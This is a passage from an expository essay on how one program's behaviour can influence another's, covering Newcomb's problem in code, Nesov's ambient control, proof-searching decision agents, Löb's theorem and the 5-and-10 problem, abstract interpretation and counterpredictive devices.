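Whatever `agent()` computes becomes the value of `action`. The environment is now a function that takes `action` as input, like Alexei's video game, and an agent can maximise it in the ordinary way. An agent that does this takes both boxes, because `agent2()` stays fixed while `action` varies.

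Nesov calls this mistake explicit dependence bias, which means trusting the dependence that the problem statement mentions and neglecting another that matters just as much. His remedy is to plug in the parameter and forget where it was. The program `world3(agent())` takes no input, and once you substitute the code of `world3`, it is the same as `world2()`. The agent then has to reconstruct every dependence from only its own definition and the world's.

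Emmy had no function to maximise, but `world3` shows that supplying one may not help, because it can be the wrong one. The right function for this problem replaces both `agent()` and `agent2()` with `action`. A critic of Nesov's approach argued that any sensible decision problem comes with its question properly stated, so the right function is part of the problem. Nesov replied that believing a right function exists doesn't help anyone find it. Anyone who has already found it has answered the question about influence for that case.

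### Other people's thoughts, and a log of everything

Nesov calls this kind of influence ambient control. The agent potentially controls the world from anywhere that facts about its decision have consequences, rather than from a particular location. Part of its task is to find those places.

Nesov mentions in a 2025 comment that you affect the physical world through your place in it and also through other people's reasoning about what you might do. A familiar example is a colleague who never makes a proposal because she expects you to object. The objection you never made still influenced her, through her opinion of how you would react rather than through a copy of you in her head.

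This influence is easy to overrate. One argument on LessWrong was that you should do as much damage as possible to a bully who attacks you, regardless of the harm to yourself, because it is good to be the kind of person bullies expect to do that. The objection was that a bully can't read your source code and is bad at simulating you, so whether you would retaliate has little effect on whether he expects it, while retaliating has real harmful consequences for you, such as arrest. `agent2()` always matches `agent()`, but most of the predictors that people meet match them only loosely, so an account of influence that applies to people will have to allow for degrees.

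Nesov's other case is a program that goes through all programs, on all inputs, and writes every step of every run on an output tape. Some runs never end, so it runs each one a few steps at a time, in turn. It takes no input and is short enough to specify easily. Nesov nevertheless says that what a mathematician ate for breakfast controls its output, because one of the logged programs describes the mathematician's decision.

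It is hard to see what the mathematician's decision has changed. Whether he eats toast or porridge, the tape records people very like him eating each, since there are programs that produce each. His decision matters only to a reader who asks about the run of the particular program that describes him, and to ask about that run the reader must already have found him. Nesov accepts something close to this. He says that the dependence would be hard to find, that nobody has to find it to run the logging program, and that it is part of how you interpret the program.

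Every other decision that a program can make controls the log in the same sense. The 2016 post on embedding programs discussed a similar program, which computes every Boolean expression, and treated it as a reason to reject the post's own definition. Nesov is willing to accept the corresponding result for control. His case has a practical side, since the log is so simple that anyone, anywhere, could analyse it and act on what they found. But then the analysis of a particular run connects the mathematician to other people's actions, and those people could do the same analysis without the log.

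Another participant in that discussion described the case differently. Both the real world and the log depend on the result of an abstract computation in which a brain like the mathematician's selects a breakfast. If the mathematician identifies himself with that computation, he can claim to control both, but then he lives in the log as much as in the world. If he identifies himself with a particular physical body, it seems misleading to say that he controls the log, because the computation controls him as well. On this description, the man and the log both depend on the computation, and neither influences the other.

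### Counting equivalents as the agent

A defender of the containment account can say that `agent2()` is the agent in every way that matters. On this view, we should count any program with the same output as the agent, and any model of the agent, as an occurrence of the agent, and vary all of these together. This works for `world2()`, where it gives two holes and payoffs of 1,000,000 and 1,000. Yudkowsky's theory is similar in that it represents the decision-maker as a computation with which other processes can be correlated, and it recommends taking one box.

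No general method can find all the equivalents, because it would have to solve the halting problem, as with embedding up to equivalence. An outsider who knows that `agent()` and `agent2()` both halt can run them and compare the results. The agent can't do this while it is still deciding, because it would have to run itself.

The 2012 post proposes that the agent compare source code using a module called the Correlator, which looks for proofs, up to some length, that two programs have the same structure and therefore the same output. A commenter objected that an agent might be too weak to evaluate two functions `f()` and `g()` but would still need to know that `f()+g()` equals `g()+f()`. The proposer derived this equality by comparing pieces of code, but conceded that to do so the agent must reason about arbitrary pieces of code, including some that don't exist in the world program.

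Equal output is also far too weak a standard for constant programs, which is why Parrot counted as Counter. It can fail even in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent takes both boxes, so `agent()` returns 2. The 2 in `agent() == 2` is a constant program with the same output, so it also counts as an occurrence of the agent. If we vary all the occurrences together, each test in `world2()` compares a thing with itself and always succeeds. The opaque box is then always empty, the extra is always 1,000, and the agent concludes that its choice makes no difference.

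Counting only genuine models of the agent would leave out some predictors, because a predictor may establish a single fact about the agent without reproducing its computation. Suppose the agent spends a year calculating some enormous number *n*, then takes one box if *n*(*n* + 1) is even and both if it is odd. The predictor can prove that the agent will take one box without calculating *n*, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Or suppose there is a third option, and the predictor can prove only that the agent won't choose it. The predictor's output then differs in kind from the agent's, so no part of the predictor needs to be equivalent to the agent, but what happens in the world may still depend on what the predictor proved. White's chess program likewise relies on a single fact when it uses only the fact that Black would recapture.

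If we call even this a model of the agent, then "model" means any process whose result depends on the agent's behaviour, and that dependence is what we wanted the account to explain.

It is also unclear which program the equivalents should be equivalent to. *what program are you* discusses economist Robin Hanson's question about the advice to choose as though you controlled the output of the computation you implement. Under that advice, you should choose as though you controlled every physical object if your program is the laws of physics, but only the state you are in if every distinct physical state is a different program. One reply was that the choice of program needn't matter. When a pocket calculator shows 6 after you type 3 + 3, you can treat the 6 as a fact about addition or about that arrangement of transistors, and sound reasoning from either won't lead you to a false conclusion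 about another calculator. Another participant asked whether, in a game against an opponent with a slightly different program, he should see himself as controlling both players. He agreed that a general theory of reasoning about unknown logical facts would make the question unnecessary. But such a theory would also make the defender's reply unnecessary, because once you can infer what `agent2()` returns from what `agent()` returns, calling one an occurrence of the other adds nothing.

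A bolder defence is that anything that reliably matches you must have you somewhere in its history. A transcript of a conversation contains no speaker, but you had to say the words before anyone could type them. Similarly, if a box always prints "true" and a trustworthy predictor tells you that the box will match your answer, the predictor must have learned something about you. This is plausible for predictors in the physical world, which have to get their information from somewhere. It doesn't help with programs considered on their own, because a lambda term has no history. Someone could write the same term after studying the agent or by typing at random, and it would behave identically either way.

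### Five tests

Nesov does not list what a satisfactory account would have to do, but these cases suggest five tests.

1. The account must not require a written occurrence. It should find that `agent()` influences `world2()` through `agent2()`, whose code may look nothing like the agent's, and it should still work when `agent3()` replaces the agent's own call.

2. It must give a direction. Equality of output holds equally well both ways round, so it can't tell us whether the predictor's output depends on the agent's or the reverse. Replacing a part does give a direction, from the part to the whole.

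3. It must not relate every pair of programs. Containment up to equal behaviour fails this test, as would an account on which any two programs with the same output influence each other. The logging program is a borderline case. An account may allow that every decision influences the log, but it should not follow that every decision influences everything.

4. It must separate influence from a shared source. Suppose that a third program finds the thousandth prime by a different method from Counter's and also prints 9. Neither program analyses the other, and arithmetic fixes both results. People who mainly want a theory of good decisions may reject this test, since an agent in Newcomb's problem should take one box whether `agent2()` studied it or merely shares its way of reasoning. But then they are asking which outputs go together, and Nesov asked how one program's behaviour influences another's.

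5. It must cover programs that nobody built for the purpose. An interpreter with a slot for a description, or a world with a parameter called `action`, comes with its dependence on display, and `world3` shows that even this can mislead. A general account has to start from two pieces of code with no such labels.

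## Can proofs supply the missing influence?

To find out where its decision matters, an agent can try to prove what the world will output if the agent outputs 1 and what the world will output if the agent outputs 2, instead of searching the world's code for occurrences of itself. The proof can go through `agent2()` as easily as through an explicit call to `agent()`.

The idea goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Suppose you are a program with source code S and must choose an output for an input you have received. Dai asks what the consequences are if S returns Y on this input instead of Z. Every program that calls S on this input will receive Y, and you can trace what it then does differently. Dai calls these computational consequences. Another program might call S′, a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, and your choice must affect that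 program too. Dai calls effects of this wider kind logical consequences. They can also arise when another subroutine returns only the first bit of S's output, or agrees with S only on some inputs.

Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory. The program holds a list of the programs it cares about and picks the output it expects to make them run best. The theory is called updateless because the program doesn't revise its probabilities for the listed programs when it receives an input. Dai had no method for working out logical consequences, so he assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply beliefs about them. He described reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

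A year later Slepnev replaced this subroutine with a search for proofs, building on Nesov's idea of ambient control. Nesov explained in *Controlling Constant Programs* why proofs might be enough. An agent usually can't infer whether a statement about its own decision, such as "`agent()` returns 1", is true, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. If it has already proved that the statement implies something else, returning 1 makes that true as well.

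### Searching for a reason to act

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* has the source code of both `agent()` and `world()`. It reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express facts about programs because numbers can encode programs and their runs. The agent does the following:

1. It goes through every proof up to a fixed length.
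2. It records each theorem of the form "`agent() = a` implies `world() = u`".
3. When the search ends, it finds the theorem with the largest `u` and returns the `a` in that theorem.

In the original `world()`, the theorems it needs follow from the world's code alone. In `world2()`, the agent also has to prove that `agent2() = agent()`. Since the prediction then has to match the choice, two implications follow:

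- `agent() = 1` implies `world2() = 1000000`.
- `agent() = 2` implies `world2() = 1000`.

Nesov calls this pair of implications a moral argument for returning 1, because proving it justifies the agent in returning 1. The agent takes one box.

The agent has to prove that the two outputs are equal without knowing what they are. Suppose `agent2()` is a translation of `agent()` into another programming language. A proof that the translation preserves outputs is enough, and it can be short even if both programs run for years. Without a theorem like this, the agent can prove only that one box pays either 1,000,000 or 0, and that two boxes pay either 1,001,000 or 1,000. Neither result gives a single payoff for an action, which is what the agent is looking for. So the agent doesn't need to be told where the predictor is, but it does need to understand the predictor well enough to relate the predictor's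 output to its own.

One of the two implications in the moral argument has the premise "`agent()` returns 2", which is false because the agent returns 1. In ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so why doesn't the agent prove that taking two boxes pays a billion?

Slepnev answers that the agent would refute its own proof. Suppose it proved both that two boxes pay 1,000 and that two boxes pay 2,000. It could then prove that it won't take two boxes, because 1,000 is not 2,000. From this it could prove that two boxes pay any amount, including one greater than every other on its list. It would therefore take two boxes after proving that it wouldn't, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only true statements, and the limit on proof length leaves room for the few extra steps, the agent never finds a second payoff for the same action. The agent can't use this argument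 itself, because it would have to prove that PA is consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of PA's strength can prove its own consistency.

A deterministic program can therefore go through options it will never take and find a definite consequence for each, which is what Slepnev means by a reduction of "could". But one commenter pointed out that the argument guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose the agent proves that returning 1 implies a payoff of 5 and that returning 2 implies a payoff of 1,000. It will return 2 and get 1,000. Nothing similarly confirms that it would have got 5 by returning 1, and the commenter thought this claim had no clear meaning except that the search found the theorem. This hardly matters to an agent that only wants a good decision, but it matters a great deal for influence, because whether the world depends on the agent's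 output is a question about the outputs it doesn't give.

### Every program implies every other

Could we say that P influences Q if PA proves implications from P's output to Q's? Let P and Q be any two constant programs that halt, with outputs *p* and *q*.

PA can prove the output of any program that halts, because a complete record of the run serves as a proof. So PA proves that P = *p* and that Q = *q*. Let *a* be any number other than *p*. PA proves that P ≠ *a*, and from this it follows that

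P = *a* implies Q = *b*

for every number *b*. PA also proves that P = *p* implies Q = *q*, because it proves Q = *q* without any premise.

Assuming PA is consistent, these are the only implications. P's actual output implies Q's actual output, and every other output of P implies everything. The list depends only on the two outputs, so it is the same for Counter and Reader as for Counter and Parrot. Asking for a proof that the outputs are equal doesn't help, since PA also proves that Counter's output equals Parrot's.

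Slepnev's agent avoids this result only because it limits the length of the proofs it checks. A proof of its output by simulation would have to record the agent checking every proof up to that limit, so the proof would be longer than the limit. Nesov therefore distinguishes what is true, what is provable in the theory, and what the agent proves before it has to act. His moral arguments belong to the third category, and they stop being informative if the agent can prove everything provable in the theory.

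An example from the discussion of Slepnev's post shows why true implications are not enough for a decision. A world pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Suppose that the agent relies on a source of advice, which supplies these two implications:

- `agent() = 1` implies `world() = 1`.
- `agent() = 2` implies `world() = 5`.

The agent returns 2, since 5 is more than 1. Both implications are then true, one because the world does return 5 and the other because its premise is false. The agent has lost 995 by acting on true advice. Slepnev concluded that the distinction between truth and provability seemed to be "the heart of decision theory".

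### Five dollars or ten

Provable implications can mislead an agent in the same way. The standard example is called the 5-and-10 problem. An agent can take either five dollars or ten, and the world pays whatever it takes:

```
world():
    return 10 if agent() == 10 else 5
```

Suppose the agent takes ten unless it has a proof that five is better. To keep the example small, let it look for a proof of only one statement, S:

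`agent() = 5` implies `world() = 5`, and `agent() = 10` implies `world() = 0`.

If PA proves S, the agent takes five; otherwise it takes ten. This looks safe because taking ten obviously doesn't lead to a payoff of 0.

The problem involves a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true", then PA proves S. PA can therefore prove the quoted conditional only for statements that it already proves, even though the conditional seems harmless for any statement.

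Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", and add "S is false" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA doesn't prove S. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "S is false" to PA leads to a contradiction exactly when PA proves S. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So the enlarged theory is inconsistent, which means that PA proves S.

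Now apply this to the agent:

1. Suppose that PA proves S. By its code, the agent takes five.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of S is true. The agent doesn't take ten, so the second half has a false premise and is true as well. Hence S is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use nothing but the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves "if PA proves S, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

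The agent takes five dollars. It was wrong to think that ten would pay nothing, but the implication it relied on is true, only because relying on it led the agent to take five. Benson-Tilsen (2014) calls the general difficulty the problem of spurious counterfactuals and studies it in proof-searching agents that have too much knowledge of themselves. This agent is an idealisation, because no program can always tell whether PA proves a given statement. But a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length, so an agent that searches for long enough can fail in the same way.

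Slepnev's agent would take the ten dollars. If it proved that taking ten pays 0, it would also prove from the world's code that taking ten pays 10. From these two results it would prove that it won't take ten, and therefore that taking ten pays a million, so it would take ten. The problem arises when an agent acts on one argument without checking what else it could prove.

Checking a proof for mistakes doesn't protect an agent from being led to a bad action. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the agent receives a proof from somebody else and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious searcher can keep searching until it finds a valid proof in favor of a bad action. If such a proof exists, the agent will take that action, which makes the proof's conclusion true. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists.

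### Doing what you have proved you won't do

One remedy is for the agent to take any action that it proves it won't take. People call this playing chicken with the universe. Nesov recalled first writing the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." If the agent's formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent never has to act on this rule. A proof that it won't take ten dollars would make it take them, which would make the proved statement false, so a sound system contains no such proof.

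The cleanest results use an imaginary device called a halting oracle, which reports whether any given program halts. An agent with this device can find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, by asking whether a search for the proof would ever end. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent A in a universe program U. Both can consult the oracle, and A reasons in a formal system such as PA:

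1. If the system proves that A won't take some action, A takes that action.
2. Otherwise, A looks for a payoff *u* for each action *a* such that the system proves "A = *a* implies U = *u*". If some action has no such payoff, A gives up.
3. A takes the action with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, the system proves that taking one box pays 1,000,000 and that taking two boxes pays 1,000, since both facts follow from U's code. If it also proved that taking one box pays 42, it would prove that A doesn't take one box, and step 1 would make A do something the system had proved it wouldn't do. A sound system therefore proves only one payoff for each action, and A takes one box.

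The same reasoning works for any universe in which the system proves a payoff for every action. Slepnev could say exactly how A's choice is optimal, which he couldn't do for his earlier agent. A returns the action that its formal system proves to be best, if there is one. The derivation that links all halting programs doesn't apply to A, because A is not an ordinary program and no finite record of its run determines the oracle's answers. The system can't prove that A takes one box. It would have to prove that there is no proof that A won't take two boxes, because such a proof would make A take two, and it can't establish this much about its own reliability.

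Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, later wrote such agents as formulas of PA, so that no program has to call an oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* translates the oracle agent into provability logic, a logic for reasoning about what a theory can prove. It uses a small universe that gives a payoff of 10 for one action and 5 for the other.

Nisan also showed that two agents defined by the same formula cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. The first proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev suspected the theorem was unnecessary, and Nisan later found a proof without it. However, the link between the players depended on a detail of how they searched for it. The formula treated cooperation and defection differently,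 and when Nisan swapped the labels of the two moves, the result needed a separate proof.

Games between different players are harder to analyze. A commenter asked Slepnev what A would do against an opponent that cooperates only if both make the same move. Slepnev gave an eight-step argument that A would find no complete set of proofs and give up, but withdrew it when the same commenter found a fatal mistake. He wrote that "we have no foothold at all" when the players' payoffs differ.

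The guarantee covers only agents that follow the rule, which is a more basic limitation for Nesov's question. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply a proof search to a program that always returns Low. The program has three possible actions, High, Med and Low, and the environment rewards them with 3, 2 and 1. The search starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that provably leads to it. PA proves that the program never returns Med, so if the search considers Med before High, it finds a proof that Med leads to 3. The method therefore picks Med as the best action, although the environment's rewards show that High is best.

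Nesov considered something similar to making the program play chicken to see what depends on it. He first thought the rule solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, since it yields a consistent theory of the consequences of each possible action. He then realised there was an easier way to get such theories, which is to replace the agent with an equivalent program that can't be analysed within the formal system. But this requires finding every instance of the agent in the world, and anyone who can do that has already solved the problem.

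### What is lost when the search has to stop

Turing machines and lambda terms have no halting oracle, so an agent that actually runs must limit its proofs, as Slepnev's first agent did, and can apply the chicken rule only to the proofs it has time to find. Slepnev objected that the limit is a "magic constant", because nothing in the universe program determines what it should be. If it is too low, the agent misses the theorem that connects it to `agent2()`. If the agent instead searches without a limit and acts on the first suitable theorem for each action, it may find a spurious one first and stop there. The limited agent's choice is also not optimal in the precise sense that the oracle agent's is, since a higher limit could lead to a different choice.

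The limit also brings back the derivation about halting programs. An agent with a limited proof search is a program that halts, so PA proves its output, and also proves that any other output would have every absurd consequence. The agent doesn't find these proofs because they are too long. An observer with more time can find them all, and for that observer the agent's decision implies nothing in particular about the world.

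Even the limited agent needs the complete source code of its world, but Emmy is smaller than her world and, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

A reader of Slepnev's post proposed separating sensible implications from silly ones by looking at their proofs. On this proposal, "P implies Q" is silly if its shortest proof works by disproving P or proving Q outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such criterion by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Whether an implication counted as silly would then depend on how the system's rules were written.

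A further problem is that an implication can seem wrong even if nobody can disprove its premise. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a case of this kind against a conjecture of Garrabrant's. The universe pays 5 for action 2. For action 1 it pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Mathematicians generally believe that PA is consistent, so it seems that action 1 would pay 10. PA nevertheless proves that it pays 0:

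1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1. By its code, PA proves that action 1 pays 10.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. Putting these together, PA proves that the universe pays 10, and so that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the universe pays 0.

This proof doesn't disprove its premise, because PA, if consistent, can't prove that the agent avoids action 1. Proving that would again amount to PA proving its own consistency. The proof is short and uses the code of both programs in a relevant way. But it still doesn't show what would happen if the agent took action 1, at least if we picture arithmetic staying the same while the agent's choice changes.

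### From programs to definitions

Nesov later dropped the requirement that the world be a program. In his more general version, the agent starts with a theory such as PA or set theory and adds axioms defining two symbols, A for the actual action and O for the actual outcome. A moral argument then has the form "A = 1 implies O = 100,000", with no mention of anyone's code.

The axioms for O need not describe a program. The agent never runs the world to find out what O is. It only proves things about O, so O can be a real number, an infinite set or any other mathematical structure that axioms can define. Any correct definition of the action A will also do, even one that gives no method for computing it. Nesov concludes that nothing is in principle exempt from ambient control. Some things are just constant for a given agent, because every action it considers leads to the same outcome.

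The agent has to work with the definitions of A and O, not their values. If it proved that A = 2 while it still had time to search, it could prove that A = 1 leads to some enormous reward, and would choose 1. Knowing the outcome in advance is dangerous for a similar reason. If the agent knows that O = 1,000 and then proves that A = 1 implies O = 500, it can prove that A = 1 leads to a contradiction, and therefore to an enormous reward.

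Nesov also recovers the function that a decision problem usually supplies. He replaces the outcome with its utility U, a measure of how good it is. The agent looks for a function *F* such that it can prove *F*(A) = U and can also prove an explicit value of *F*(X) for each possible action X. There is at most one such function on the possible actions. If *F* and *G* both qualified but gave different values for X, the agent could prove that A = X implies two different utilities, and we have seen that a consistent agent of this kind never proves that.

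Counter and Reader both print 9, so *f*(*x*) = *x*, *f*(*x*) = 9 and *f*(*x*) = 18 − *x* all map Counter's output to Reader's. Suppose a student can prove that Reader prints whatever Counter prints, but has no time to find the thousandth prime. The student can prove that the first function is correct, but proving that either of the others is correct would require knowing that Counter prints 9. For Parrot, which has a single instruction, the student can prove only that the constant function is correct. The proofs within the student's reach therefore give the intuitive answer that Reader's output varies with Counter's but Parrot's doesn't.

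If the student then finds the thousandth prime, all three functions become provable for both programs and the difference disappears. Some of it may disappear sooner. A student who knows that every prime greater than 2 is odd can already prove that Counter doesn't print 4, and can therefore prove that "Counter prints 4" implies any statement.

### Whose proofs?

Of the five tests, proof search does best on the one that the containment account failed, because it doesn't need the agent to be written out in the universe program. Slepnev notes that if someone scrambles a universe program into an equivalent one, the agent can still win, provided its formal system can prove the equivalence. Soares and Fallenstein say that the proof implicitly identifies the agent in the environment, however the agent is embedded there.

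The direction of influence is harder to get from proofs. The link in `world2()` is an equality, so the agent can prove that `agent2() = 2` implies `agent() = 2` just as easily as the reverse. It can even prove that if the world pays 1,000, the agent takes both boxes, but this doesn't make the payoff a cause of the choice. The direction comes from the agent treating its own output as the thing to choose and everything else as a consequence. A predictor with its own aims could run the same search and treat the agent's decision as a consequence of the prediction.

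Proof search also fails to distinguish influence from a shared source. Given two programs that find the thousandth prime by different methods, the student can prove that both methods are correct, and therefore that the outputs are equal, without calculating either output. The same theorem connects Counter with Reader, so it doesn't show whether one program analyses the other or merely agrees with it.

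Unlimited proof relates every pair of programs. Limited proof avoids this to a degree that depends on the limit. Results are mixed for programs that nobody built for the purpose. The search can start from two unlabelled pieces of code, but Nesov assumes that someone has listed the possible actions. The program that always returns Low also shows what can happen to an ordinary program that has no rule against spurious proofs.

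This raises the question of whether influence, on this account, is a relation between two programs or between two programs and a reasoner. The best argument for including a reasoner is that the provable connections between Counter, Reader and Parrot change when the student learns one more fact about primes, even though the programs' code stays the same. Probability behaves similarly on many views, since the probability that a shuffled deck has an ace on top depends on what you have seen of the deck. A comment under Slepnev's post similarly describes decisions in general as "all about lack of logical transparency". On that view, a reasoner who could see all of arithmetic at once would have nothing left to decide.

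The best argument for using proofs with two programs is that one of the programs can be the reasoner. When `agent()` decides what to do about `world2()`, its own code specifies the formal system, the order of the search and the limit. The code of the two programs therefore determines whether `agent()` proves within that limit that its output determines the payoff. A higher limit might give another answer, but it would also make `agent()` a different program. On this reading, the limit is no more arbitrary than any other line of the agent's code, and Slepnev's complaint about a magic constant is much weaker.

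This second argument is sound for agents that search for proofs about themselves. It doesn't extend to Counter, which proves nothing and doesn't reason about Reader, or to the chess program that defends its pawns by accident. For such pairs, the proofs have to come from a separate reasoner, which we need to specify. We could choose a standard reasoner, with a fixed formal system and a fixed limit, but that choice would decide the hard cases. Nesov asked for a relation between two programs of any kind, and the proof account seems to give a relation among three things, the two programs and a reasoner.

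Our own judgements are hard to fit into the proof account. Someone who knows that all three programs print 9 still thinks that Reader's output follows Counter's and that Parrot's doesn't. A defender of the account can reply that this person sets the knowledge aside and asks what they could prove without it. But it isn't clear how much they should set aside. If they forget that the thousandth prime is 7919 but remember that the 999th is 7907, they can work out the 9 again by testing the next few odd numbers. If they forget enough arithmetic to prevent this, they may no longer be able to prove that Reader's method works.

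## What is it for one program to reason about another?

The proof account seems to need a reasoner as well as two programs. Nesov also describes such a pair as one in which the second program analyses the first, which suggests that the second program, the predictor, is the reasoner. On this reading, the agent influences the predictor because the predictor produces its output by working out facts about the agent. We then need to know what counts as working out facts about a program, and how this differs from happening to be right.

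### Running, quoting and deriving

The simplest way to find out what a program prints is to run it. A program can also hold another program's code as data without running it, as a text editor does. In the lambda calculus, this is the difference between `f M` and `f ⌈M⌉`, where only the second lets `f` read the code of `M`.

To analyse another program, a program must establish some fact about the other's behaviour. Having its source code is not enough. A world that pays a dollar if the agent's source code is a prime number has the code, but computes nothing about what the agent does. One way to analyse a program is to run it, since the record of the run proves what the output is. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a successful simulation as a kind of proof. An analysis can also establish a fact about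 the program's behaviour without carrying out most of the run.

### Facts about a run that nobody carries out

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced a general method for this in 1977, called abstract interpretation. The idea is to run a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Take this program:

```
x = 7919
i = 0
while i < 20:
    x = x * x + 2
    i = i + 1
print(x)
```

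The number it prints has more than four million digits. To find out whether the number is odd, we can replace every value with one of three labels: even, odd or unknown. The labels have their own arithmetic. Odd times odd is odd, odd plus even is odd, even times anything is even, and unknown plus anything is unknown. The analysis then goes like this:

1. Before the loop, `x` is odd and `i` is even.
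2. In the loop, `x * x` is odd, and adding 2 leaves it odd. Adding 1 to `i` makes it odd.
3. The next pass can therefore begin with `i` even or odd, so the label for `i` becomes unknown. The label for `x` stays odd.
4. Going through the loop again with these labels changes neither of them. They are therefore correct for every pass, and the program prints an odd number.

The analysis would take just as long if the loop ran a million times.

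An analysis is sound if whatever it reports is true. For the labels, let γ(odd) be the set of odd numbers, γ(even) the set of even numbers, and γ(unknown) the set of all whole numbers. The analysis is sound if, at every point in every run, each variable's value belongs to γ of its label. We can check this one operation at a time. For multiplication, if *a* is in γ(A) and *b* is in γ(B), then *a* × *b* must be in γ of the label that the table gives for A × B. If every operation passes, and merging two labels never leaves out a possible value, the whole analysis is sound.

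A sound analysis can still be uninformative, because the label "unknown" is never wrong. If *n* is labelled "unknown", so is *n*(*n* + 1), although the product is always even. We could add a rule about consecutive numbers, but no set of rules would cover every case. By Rice's theorem, no analyser that always halts can correctly answer, for every program, whether that program ever prints an odd number, so a sound one must sometimes answer "unknown".

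Rice's theorem has another consequence that bears directly on Nesov's question. If an analyser always halts and its answer depends only on what the analysed program does when run, it must give every program the same answer. Otherwise it would decide a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, which the theorem rules out. So any analyser that always halts and doesn't give every program the same answer responds partly to how programs are written. For example, if `n` is unknown, the parity label for `print(2 * n)` is even and the label for `print(n + n)` is unknown, although both print the same number.

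This result doesn't apply to an interpreter, because an interpreter may run forever. Its output can depend entirely on the behaviour of the program it interprets, but only because it waits for that program to finish. A predictor that must always answer in time can't be a pure function of the agent's behaviour.

### Being right by accident

Reader, Parrot and Counter all print 9. Another program, Squarer, multiplies 3 by 3 and also prints 9. Unlike Parrot, Squarer computes something, but its computation has nothing to do with Counter.

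We can test the difference by changing the description that Reader holds. If we change "thousandth prime" to "1,001st prime", the description fits a program that finds 7927, and Reader prints 7. Parrot and Squarer hold no description to change. We might therefore say that a program analyses Counter if it consists of a sound analyser applied to a description of Counter.

Soundness is necessary for one program to reason about another. Suppose Counter's code is nine lines long, and another program counts the lines and prints 9. Its output depends on Counter's code, but its answer is correct only by accident. If we added a blank line to Counter's code, the other program would wrongly print 10.

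Soundness doesn't exclude Parrot's trick. An analyser that prints 9 when given the description of Counter, and "unknown" when given anything else, is never wrong, so it is sound. But it has the answer built in, just as Parrot does.

Requiring the analyser to give informative answers about many programs doesn't help either, because we can add a rule that if the code is a single instruction to print a number, the answer is that number. The analyser then gives correct answers about infinitely many programs but still has Counter's answer built in. Requiring correct answers about programs similar to Counter, such as the one that finds the 1,001st prime, seems right, but then someone has to say which programs are similar enough. Jackson's definition of dependence has the same difficulty with "reasonable" changes.

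So whether an answer is an accident seems to be a matter of degree. The more variations of Counter a method would have got right, the less its success with Counter looks like luck. This gives a usable notion of analysis when we know which variations to consider and can find the description to vary, both of which are easy with Reader.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) needed a practical version of such a test. They had language models write programs that play games, gave each program its opponent's code, and wanted to measure how much the programs used it. Their method, which software engineers call taint analysis, marks the variable that holds the opponent's code and follows its contents through assignments, function calls and conditions. This detects whether a program reads the code, but not whether it reasons about the code, since the line counter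 reads it too.

### Doing the opposite

A program can also prevent others from analysing it, by analysing them first. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. You feed it a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. The box is simple to build and completely deterministic, but nobody who has to reveal a prediction to it can predict it correctly.

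According to Ismael, this is because the prediction is one of the causes of the event. Any calculation of what the box will do depends on the prediction, which is what the predictor is trying to calculate. Someone who keeps their prediction hidden and watches another person feed the box doesn't have this problem.

Ismael's full explanation also involves physics. To predict an event from the past, you would have to know the total state of the universe at some time, including that nothing else exists that could interfere, and nothing inside the universe can know this. With two constant programs, the circularity is the only obstacle left, because their code describes them completely and a third program can hold all of it.

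Let P be a program that prints 0 or 1 as its prediction of what D will print, and let D be a program that runs P and prints the other digit. Any prediction P prints is therefore wrong, although D predicts P perfectly by running it. If P tries to simulate D, neither program ever finishes, because each is simulating the other. If P is instead a sound analyser that always halts, it has to answer "unknown".

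D computes the prediction itself, so nobody needs to supply it. Ismael reports that Michael Scriven considered a device like this in 1965. The device has the same information as its predictor and simulates the predictor's calculation, so it must be fast enough to finish the simulation before it acts.

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) calls this trick the diagonal step, because the standard proof that no program solves the halting problem uses it. The step makes a careless predictor's prediction wrong, and it prevents a predictor that makes only provable predictions from making the prediction.

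The obstacle is the reversal, and without it two programs can predict each other. If P and D each have to match the other's output, the equations are P = D and D = P, which hold if both output 0 or both output 1. Mutual prediction also doesn't require each program to be larger than the other. A Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program, so each can produce a complete description of the other. Ismael gives an example that is the opposite of the box, in which an oracle is asked what answer it is about to display, and any answer it displays is correct.

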